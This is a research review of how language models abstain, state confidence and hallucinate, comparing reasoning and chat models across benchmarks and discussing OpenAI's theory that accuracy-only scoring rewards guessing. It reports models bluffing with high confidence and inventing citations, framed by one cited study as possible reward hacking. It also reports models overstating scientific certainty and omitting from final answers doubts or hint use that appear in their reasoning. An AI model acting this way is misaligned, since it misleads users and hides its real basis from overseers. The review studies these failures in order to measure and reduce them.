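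Results vary more widely on BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms, published by the model-ranking company Arena. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Higher reasoning settings did not reliably help, and lowered the score for several families of models. A critic's article, *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, found that more reasoning improved the score in only 8 of 25 comparisons within the same model. It also found that in some responses graded as accepting nonsense, the model had recognized the problem but treated the question as a metaphor. The scores therefore measure both whether a model notices the problem and how openly it objects.

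OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI's examples of this behavior don't show how often the model fails to ask.

### Are missing examples to blame?

Reasoning models may handle unanswerable questions badly because developers never included any in their training data, rather than because of reasoning itself. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly suggest that Tulu 3 struggles with missing information because its fine-tuning data seems to contain few examples of it. The success of adding SUM problems to training also supports this explanation.

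Li and Gu tested how little training a model needs, using a single problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The problem gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it. They gave one copy of the model the problem along with an instruction to abstain if it was unanswerable. They then trained a second copy, without the instruction, to match the first copy's next-token probabilities as it worked on the problem. Neither copy was told whether the problem was answerable.

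After ten training steps, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable test questions, up from 47.0%. These included questions on history and graduate-level science. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Qwen3-8B's abstention rate improved by a similar amount, but that of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose only from 53.5% to 64.1%. Qwen3-4B's abstention did not improve when the researchers trained it on a version with the missing call rate restored.

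The choice of problem matters more than the paper's subtitle, *One Example Is Enough*, suggests. Li and Gu tried seven unanswerable problems individually, and two produced almost no improvement. One ordinary answerable problem raised abstention to 60.9%, so some of the gain may not depend on the problem missing information.

Ten steps on one problem are unlikely to have taught the model to detect missing facts in history and science. The instruction alone had already raised Qwen3-4B's abstention to 74.8%. The model could evidently already recognize many unanswerable questions, and training made it more willing to abstain on them. This supports the claim that reasoning ability is not the main obstacle. But training also built an explicit instruction to abstain into the model, so the example may not account for the whole effect.

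The reward also contributes to the problem, along with the data. The models in the hallucination tax study could already refuse some unanswerable questions, but lost much of that ability during training on answerable ones. That training occasionally rewarded a guess but never rewarded "I don't know". Adding unanswerable problems without changing the reward would not have helped, since no answer to them could be correct and every response would have scored zero. Shi and colleagues added the problems and a reward for abstaining at the same time, so their results can't show how much the data and the reward each contributed.

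These training experiments used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. For larger models, the best evidence is Claude's improvement on BullshitBench v2, from 43% for Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6. Arena takes this as a sign that developers can train models to detect nonsense, but the scores don't show which change in training was responsible.

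## Is a model's stated confidence more accurate after long reasoning?

A model's stated confidence is usually more accurate when it reasons before answering than when it doesn't. Longer reasoning adds little, and on hard factual questions the model's confidence can rise while its accuracy hardly changes. Published studies seem to conflict partly because they compare different things. Some also rely on calibration error alone, which falls whenever an overconfident model gets more questions right, even if its stated confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

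### Reasoning models did better in 33 of 36 comparisons

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found the clearest evidence of improvement. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA (the unambiguous questions from Natural Questions), tested factual recall. The other four were hard multiple-choice exams in mathematics and other subjects. They prompted every model to work out an answer, consider its confidence, and then choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

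In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Each cell below gives the chat model's result on factual questions, then the reasoning model's.

| Models | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
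|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5, OR1-Preview | 71.8% → 73.8% | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.769 → 0.795 | 51.7% → 47.0% | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

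The NonambigQA results are the most convincing. All four reasoning models in the table got fewer questions right than their counterparts, which would normally worsen an overconfident model's ECE. Yet both ECE and AUROC improved. Some individual gains are small. With 1,000 questions, an AUROC near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.015, so chance could explain R1-Distill-Qwen's gain on TriviaQA, but not GLM-Z1's.

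The table omits two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, because their published results are identical to three decimal places on every measure and question set. Two different models are very unlikely to produce the same figures, so one set is probably a copying error. Without Qwen3, the count would be 27 of 30, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Confidence was much less informative on some of the exams. On SuperGPQA's non-mathematical questions, the reasoning models' AUROCs ranged from 0.537 to 0.593, where 0.5 is chance. R1-Distill-Qwen had a much better Brier score than its counterpart on these questions (0.305 compared with 0.416), but its AUROC was only 0.015 higher. It was less overconfident in general but not much better at identifying its errors.

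### Considering alternatives matters most

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues stopped each chain of thought at eleven points, from the beginning to the end, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration and discrimination improved fairly steadily as they reasoned, except for Qwen3's expected calibration error. The chat models' confidence showed no consistent trend and sometimes got worse.

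A model's confidence can change even when its answer stays the same. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", at every point. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 edited the chains for two of these tests. In one, it removed or rephrased hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In the other, it removed alternatives and changes of direction, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

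| Chain of thought | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the part about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives hurt calibration most, while removing the model's explicit thoughts about its confidence made little difference. The model seems to base its confidence mainly on how its work on the question went. A model that has considered and rejected three other names has more information about its answer than one that has only listed reasons in favour.

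Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones (a higher AUROC). Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model almost always stating one of two confidence levels, 65% or 95%. But using fewer levels doesn't normally raise AUROC, because it turns ranked pairs into ties. The hedges may have lowered the model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and removing them made the difference clearer. Or GPT-4.1 may have known some of the answers and written more firmly when the model was right.

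A chat model can get the same benefit without reasoning training. When the prompt included three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The two other chat models also improved on every measure. This suggests the improvement comes from exploring the question in writing, and that reasoning training helps by making models do this by default.

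### Longer reasoning can increase confidence in wrong answers

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets. On the three hardest, the models typically stated more than 85% confidence, including for wrong answers. Claude was the best calibrated overall, and Gemini and o3-mini were the most overconfident.

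This part of the study had no matched non-reasoning models, so it shows that reasoning models are overconfident but not that reasoning caused the overconfidence. The researchers mention that GPT-4 had a much lower calibration error on some exam questions before OpenAI trained it on human feedback. That figure was calculated from GPT-4's token probabilities rather than from percentages the model stated, so it isn't a suitable baseline.

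Mei and colleagues also tested Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Averaged over the five question sets, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration, even though the paper's main finding is that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. The effect on calibration varied by question set. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

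The GPQA figures also allow a rough estimate of how the models' confidence changed. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Under that assumption, a 10.8-point rise in accuracy and a 5.5-point fall in ECE imply that average confidence rose by 5.3 points. So the models probably became more confident on both question sets, but accuracy rose faster than confidence only on GPQA.

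The researchers separately examined questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because every answer was wrong, ECE here equals the model's average confidence, so o3-mini's confidence in wrong answers increased with more reasoning. However, the researchers don't report how confidence in right answers changed. If it rose by more than 7 points, o3-mini's confidence could have become a better guide to which answers to trust.

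Asking a model to criticize its reasoning had mixed results. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the original reasoning and asked how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly increased the average ECE. Telling the model to look for flaws reduced ECE for o3-mini and R1, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers given 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. The reductions may not reflect better judgement, since a request to find flaws could lower confidence in every answer. That would reduce an overconfident model's ECE without helping it find its errors.

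*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) instead tested how well models judge scientists' confidence in a statement. Models read 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and guessed whether the IPCC's scientists had labelled each one with low, medium, high or very high confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% with a reasoning budget of 0 tokens and by 21.3% with 384 tokens. On a similar test about causes of cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

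More reasoning made the model exaggerate scientific certainty, which could mislead users. This is different from overconfidence in its own answers, because a model could correctly judge that it had only a 40% chance of guessing a label and still guess "very high" too often. Accuracy fluctuated as reasoning got longer, rising from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, falling to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returning to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

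Lacombe and colleagues also report that a search tool raised Flash's accuracy to 88.3%, and they conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the search tool may have found the published IPCC reports, where the missing labels appear beside the statements.

### Why calibration error alone misleads

Suppose a model states 92% confidence in every answer, and further training raises its accuracy from 60% to 85%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.32 to 0.07, although its stated confidence hasn't changed.

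| Accuracy | Confidence in every answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 0.32 | 0.342 | 0.5 |
| 85% | 92% | 0.07 | 0.132 | 0.5 |

The Brier score improves too, because it also depends on accuracy. Only AUROC shows that the model's confidence still contains no information about which answers are wrong. The dependence on accuracy can also make an unchanged model look worse. If the second version got 60% right on a harder test, its ECE would return to 0.32.

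*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) measured several models' stated confidence before and after reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. On mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 41% to 57% and its ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.40. Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that its average confidence was about 95% before training and 97% after. But its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.45, slightly worse than chance. For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ECE also fell, from 0.63 to 0.35, and AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.51. Qwen3-8B's AUROC on these tests instead rose from 0.51 to 0.66.

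Accuracy also explains much of the variation in Mei and colleagues' results. Across the five question sets, Gemini's accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −1, as they would if the model always stated the same high percentage. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, so its confidence may have responded more to the difficulty of the questions. These correlations are rough because they are based on only five question sets.

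### Can stated confidence identify the errors?

The studies that report discrimination show that reasoning models' stated confidence is informative but far from reliable. In Yoon and colleagues' factual tests, the reasoning models' AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. Mei and colleagues didn't report discrimination, and it doesn't apply in the usual way to Lacombe and colleagues' task.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports similar results for mathematics. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.71 with the fewest samples. Combining stated confidence with agreement between repeated answers raised the average to 0.88 with the most samples, so repeated answers provide information that a single stated percentage leaves out.

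A model's stated percentages can help rank its answers and still be poor probabilities. A model that always stated its own overall accuracy *a* would have a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). On NonambigQA, that score is 0.250 for R1-Distill-Qwen, slightly worse than its actual 0.241, and 0.248 for EXAONE-Deep, considerably better than its actual 0.289. Taken literally, EXAONE-Deep's percentages were therefore less accurate than a constant estimate, even though its AUROC of 0.743 shows that they helped rank its answers. Relabelling the confidence levels with more accurate percentages would correct much of this error.

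These percentages may partly measure a model's willingness to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was more closely related to a model's decision to answer or abstain than to whether its answer was right. The pattern held for reasoning models on expert-level multiple-choice questions and on questions with free-form answers. Stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than a measure based on token probabilities in four of seven tests with reasoning models.

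*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports only minor differences in calibration and discrimination between chat and reasoning models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a set of science questions. It suggests that the differences may be small because short factual questions offer little to reason about. However, its figures are averages over each group of models, so Yoon and colleagues' matched pairs are better evidence of what reasoning changes.

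### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies varied different things.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What the confidence was about | Reported AUROC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Chat models or reasoning models | The model's own answer | Yes |
| Mei and colleagues | Amount of reasoning | The model's own answer | No |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Amount of reasoning, including none | Scientists' confidence in a statement | No |

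Much of the conflict between the first two studies disappears if a model's calibration can improve with reasoning of normal length but not improve further when that reasoning is extended. Yoon and colleagues tested this by adding "Wait" to lengthen the chain of reasoning, and found no clear further improvement in calibration.

Difficulty probably explains most of the rest. R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated less than 55% confidence, so it would look overconfident on any test where it got fewer than half of the questions right. Its ECE was 0.042 on TriviaQA and 0.195 on NonambigQA, where its accuracy was 24 points lower. The models in Mei and colleagues' study got less than 40% right on SimpleQA, so a typical confidence above 85% would leave a gap of more than 45 points. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also reports that models mostly state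 a few high confidence values, which makes overconfidence on difficult questions hard to avoid.

The effect of extra reasoning also depends on the type of question. It can raise accuracy on a science problem, but it adds little on a question that depends on recall once the model has recalled the facts it can.

The wording of the confidence request doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Yoon and colleagues got similar results with plain percentages, with phrases alone, and with other prompts. Mei and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that asked for confidence at each step, and found little difference on average. Wording can still matter a great deal for a particular model, as tests of o3 showed.

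The timing of the model's confidence statement could matter more. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether a particular answer is right. Yoon and colleagues had the models assess their confidence inside the chain of thought, which three of them did only when forced. But removing this assessment from R1-Distill-Qwen's chains had little effect, so it is unlikely to explain the study's positive results.

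Studies conflict on how fine-tuning on written-out reasoning affects calibration. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that it often left models worse calibrated on factual questions than ordinary chat models, and that reinforcement learning partly restored calibration. Yet R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning alone, was better calibrated than its chat counterpart on both of Yoon and colleagues' factual tests. Differences in the models or questions could explain the conflict. A fair test would apply each training method to the same starting model.

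### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a very hard test written by nearly 1,000 experts. Models state their confidence as a percentage with each answer, and the test's leaderboard publishes their calibration error beside their accuracy. This error is the root mean square (RMS) of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. Scale Labs, one of the test's creators, reports on its *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard that models at launch generally had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%.

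Three months later, o3 had a much lower error. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) checked whether this was a real improvement by replacing each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
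| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

o3's confidence was not significantly better than random numbers, and the other models did far worse than random. o3 had spread its confidence almost evenly from 0 to 100%, with no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy. For all four models, the calibration error is within three points of average confidence minus accuracy, so the published figure contains little information beyond those two numbers.

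o3's confidence was not completely arbitrary, since it averaged 84% on GSM8K, an easy set of school mathematics problems. There o3 was underconfident, because it got 96.7% right. Asking it to explain its confidence raised the average to 90% and cut its calibration error from 24 to 9, although o3 never actually gave the explanation.

Accuracy has risen a great deal since then, but calibration has improved less. In August 2025, the top model on an earlier version of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. After the September 2026 update, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. If the error is still close to average confidence minus accuracy, the top model's average confidence rose from about 75% to 94%, which is why the error fell by only 11 points while accuracy rose by almost 30.

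The next two entries in 2026 both got about 46% right, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51, a difference that accuracy can't explain. Random confidence percentages would give an error of about 29 at these accuracies, or slightly less judging by Han and colleagues' baselines, so the first model was better calibrated than random and the second much worse.

These errors also vary between companies' models. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists calibration errors from February 2026 of 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 49 for GPT-5 Pro, 46 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 67 for Kimi K2.5.

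The test exaggerates how overconfident models are on ordinary questions. The organizers accepted most questions only if several leading models had failed to answer them. A model that answered 80% of expert questions correctly, with a stated confidence of 80%, would look very overconfident if tested only on questions that similar models got wrong. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. According to the Wikipedia article, an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

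### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Users usually read a model's final answer without asking for a confidence percentage, so they may miss doubts that appear only in the chain of thought. On AbstentionBench, models left some of these doubts out of their final answers. *TRAPSBench* (2026) examines the same problem in models that answer questions about videos. It classified about 100 unsupported answers from each model and marked those whose reasoning contained a doubt missing from the final output.

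The effect of reasoning varied between the pairs of models the researchers compared. In one pair, turning reasoning on raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by 4 to 13 percentage points. In another, the reasoning version abstained less. The researchers conclude that how a developer trained the reasoning matters more than whether the model reasons.

Many hedges may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) identified the point in each chain after which the model's answer no longer changed. Cutting off the rest of the chain produced the same answer, yet GPT-OSS-20B often continued to hedge and recheck its work after that point. A reader might take "wait, maybe I should check this" as a sign that the answer could still change, but it almost never did.

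Such hedges can still lower the confidence a model states when the prompt asks for a percentage. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, removing them hardly changed R1-Distill-Qwen's accuracy but made it more overconfident.

It is less clear whether this doubt is useful. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares right and wrong attempts at the same question and finds that acknowledging uncertainty in the chain did not predict whether a reasoning model was right, but expressing confidence that suited the reasoning did. The second result may be partly circular, since someone who can see that an argument is sound will also tend to judge its confidence appropriate.

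Hedges may be more informative when combined with what the model does next. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) proposes a score based on the ratio of hedging words to words that show the model checking its work. A model that writes "maybe" and then verifies the claim would get a different score from one that doesn't verify it. Because models express doubt differently, the method builds a separate vocabulary for each one.

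The chain can also contain signs of uncertainty that are missing from the answer's token probabilities. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, uncertainty measured from the answer had an AUROC of 0.492, no better than chance, while uncertainty measured from the chain had an AUROC of 0.647. The gap was smaller for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, at 0.716 for the answer and 0.759 for the chain.

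Models also differ in how much of their reasoning they report in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that someone had obtained the answer key. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B discussed the hint in its chain of thought but answered only "B", while DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in its answer. A one-letter answer would also leave out any doubts about facts, though the study did not examine these.

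## Why would rewarding only correct answers teach a model to guess?

If training rewards only correct answers, guessing is the better strategy because a guess is sometimes right, while "I don't know" is never rewarded. When researchers changed the reward in one small experiment, the model switched from answering almost every question to abstaining on almost every one. But this incentive doesn't fully explain why reasoning models guess, because chat models guessed too, and some reasoning models abstain on most of the questions they can't answer.

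### The expected score of a guess

Suppose a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and any other response earns 0, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The expected score of answering is then

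$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so *t* is the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. The table shows the result for a model with a 30% chance of being right.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Answer |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.125 | Answer |
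| 0.75 | 3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | Abstain |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t* and an abstention earns 0. It also cautions that such a rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model accurately estimates its chance of being right.

The incentive to guess also depends on the kind of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that it is strongest on multiple-choice tests, where a random pick from four options earns 0.25 points on average. On an open question, a model with no relevant information gains almost nothing by guessing, but it also loses nothing.

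In reinforcement learning, the score directly changes the model. GRPO compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, of which 4 are right, 8 are wrong and 4 are "I don't know". An outcome reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the average is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above that average, and each wrong answer or abstention is 0.25 below it. The 12 answers are on average 0.08 above it, so training shifts the model towards answering. If wrong answers scored −1 instead, the average would fall to −0.25. Abstentions would then be 0.25 above average and the 12 answers would on average be 0.08 below it, so training would shift the model towards abstaining.

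The pressure to guess is weakest on problems the model never solves. If all 16 attempts fail, every response scores the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Abstaining scores furthest below average on problems the model usually solves, where abstaining is a mistake. An outcome reward therefore doesn't directly teach a model to bluff on questions it has no chance of getting right. The model has to generalize that habit from questions where answering sometimes worked.

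### A wrong answer costs the same however confident it is

An outcome reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence. Suppose a model answers "1912" when the correct year is 1915. It earns 0 whether it states 95% confidence or 30%. If 1912 had been correct, it would have earned 1 either way. The expected reward is *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, whatever percentage the model states, so the reward gives the model no incentive to lower a percentage that is too high. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the wrong answer would be 0.90 at 95% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%.

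This gap can explain why overconfidence survives training but not why it would grow, since the reward doesn't favour high percentages either. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that RLVR tends to raise stated confidence, sometimes even for wrong answers. But one of the three studies it cites, by Mei and colleagues, compared different amounts of reasoning rather than models before and after training.

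### What OpenAI's theory proves about pretraining

The best-known version of the incentive argument is in OpenAI's September 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three co-authors. Its mathematical results mostly concern pretraining and show that a model trained to match the statistics of text will produce some falsehoods even if every statement in the text is true.

The proof links writing true statements to the easier task of recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. The researchers turn the language model into a classifier by counting a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements. If |*V*| is the number of valid ones, then

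$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration by comparing the share of statements above the cut-off in the model's output with their share in the training distribution.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and both lead to false output. It may accept a false statement because the model gives it a high probability, in which case the model will often write it. Or it may reject true statements because the model gives them low probabilities. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements as often as they occur in the training distribution. When few of the possible statements are true, most of the low-probability ones it writes must be false.

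For example, a model may have no way to infer someone's birthday. One date is true and 364 are false, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is therefore wrong about the half of the test made up of true dates, an error rate of 1/2. Since *δ* is zero here, the formula gives a minimum error rate for the model of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

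### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a related result for arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. They used an estimate associated with Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday facts would be new to the model. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to birthday claims it hasn't seen, and nearly all such claims are false. It should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

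The 2025 paper extends this result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know", neither of which the earlier proof covered. Its exact limit subtracts several terms from the share of facts seen once, including (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. With a million examples, this term alone subtracts about 12 percentage points, more than half of the 20%. With a billion, it subtracts only half a point. The guarantee is therefore useful only for very large training sets.

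Linking generation to classification also lets the theory cover errors unrelated to rare facts. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model R1 spelled out the word in its chain of thought and found the single D. The paper attributes V3's failure to a poor model for the task, since language models process text in tokens rather than letters.

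These theorems apply only to calibrated models, so they don't show that hallucination is inevitable. A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration, for instance by always answering "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their result as a claim of inevitability, and note that later training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. "Calibration" here refers to the probabilities with which a model generates statements, not to the confidence percentages it gives users, so the theorems don't predict how reasoning training will affect those percentages.

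The theory also gives no statistical cause for one well-known kind of hallucination, invented references. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on publishers' sites, in other papers and in authors' CVs, so few should appear only once in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

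### What it argues about benchmarks

For the stages after pretraining, the paper proves that if a question has a right answer, and the test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining can't be the best response. A model that is certain an answer exists must give at least one candidate a probability above zero, and that candidate has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The proof does not apply to a question with no correct answer, where every response scores zero.

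The researchers then checked ten popular benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a reasonable response with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

The paper argues, but does not prove, that these scores affect how models behave. According to the 2026 version, developers optimize benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, and so end up favouring models that guess. This is plausible, but neither version tests it by having developers train the same model for different benchmarks. OpenAI's own summary acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

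Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, also criticizes the paper for naming both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them empirically. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions, some about obscure but real publications and some with no correct citation at all. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% after later training, which suggests that pretraining is not the main source of invented references. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, but it wasn't. Later training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that follows a request for sources will produce more of them, real or not. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could prove that the reward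 causes fabrication.

The newsletter article *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, objects that better incentives can't help a model that doesn't realize it is wrong. Its example is an altered riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who can't operate on his son turns out to be the boy's mother. If the mother dies instead, the surgeon is the father, but models may still answer the familiar version. A model that is 95% sure of this wrong answer would give it even at a confidence threshold of 0.9. One reader of the article complained that the paper blames the evaluations for a fault in the technology.

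Both objections limit the argument but don't refute it. The paper lists unfamiliar questions as a separate cause of error, and a penalty can discourage a guess only when the model has some indication that it may be wrong.

### Stating the threshold in the question

OpenAI researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Suggested thresholds include 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2.) If the rule is hidden, a model that abstains often will score better under a high penalty and one that rarely abstains will score better under a low penalty, whereas a model that is told the rule could in principle do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. The researchers want established benchmarks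 to adopt the rule because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four reasoning models. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Each cell gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy only, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
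|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but one who penalized errors would adopt it, even when the models weren't told about the penalty. Stating the rule helped the models without the safeguard, especially Grok 4, and they abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

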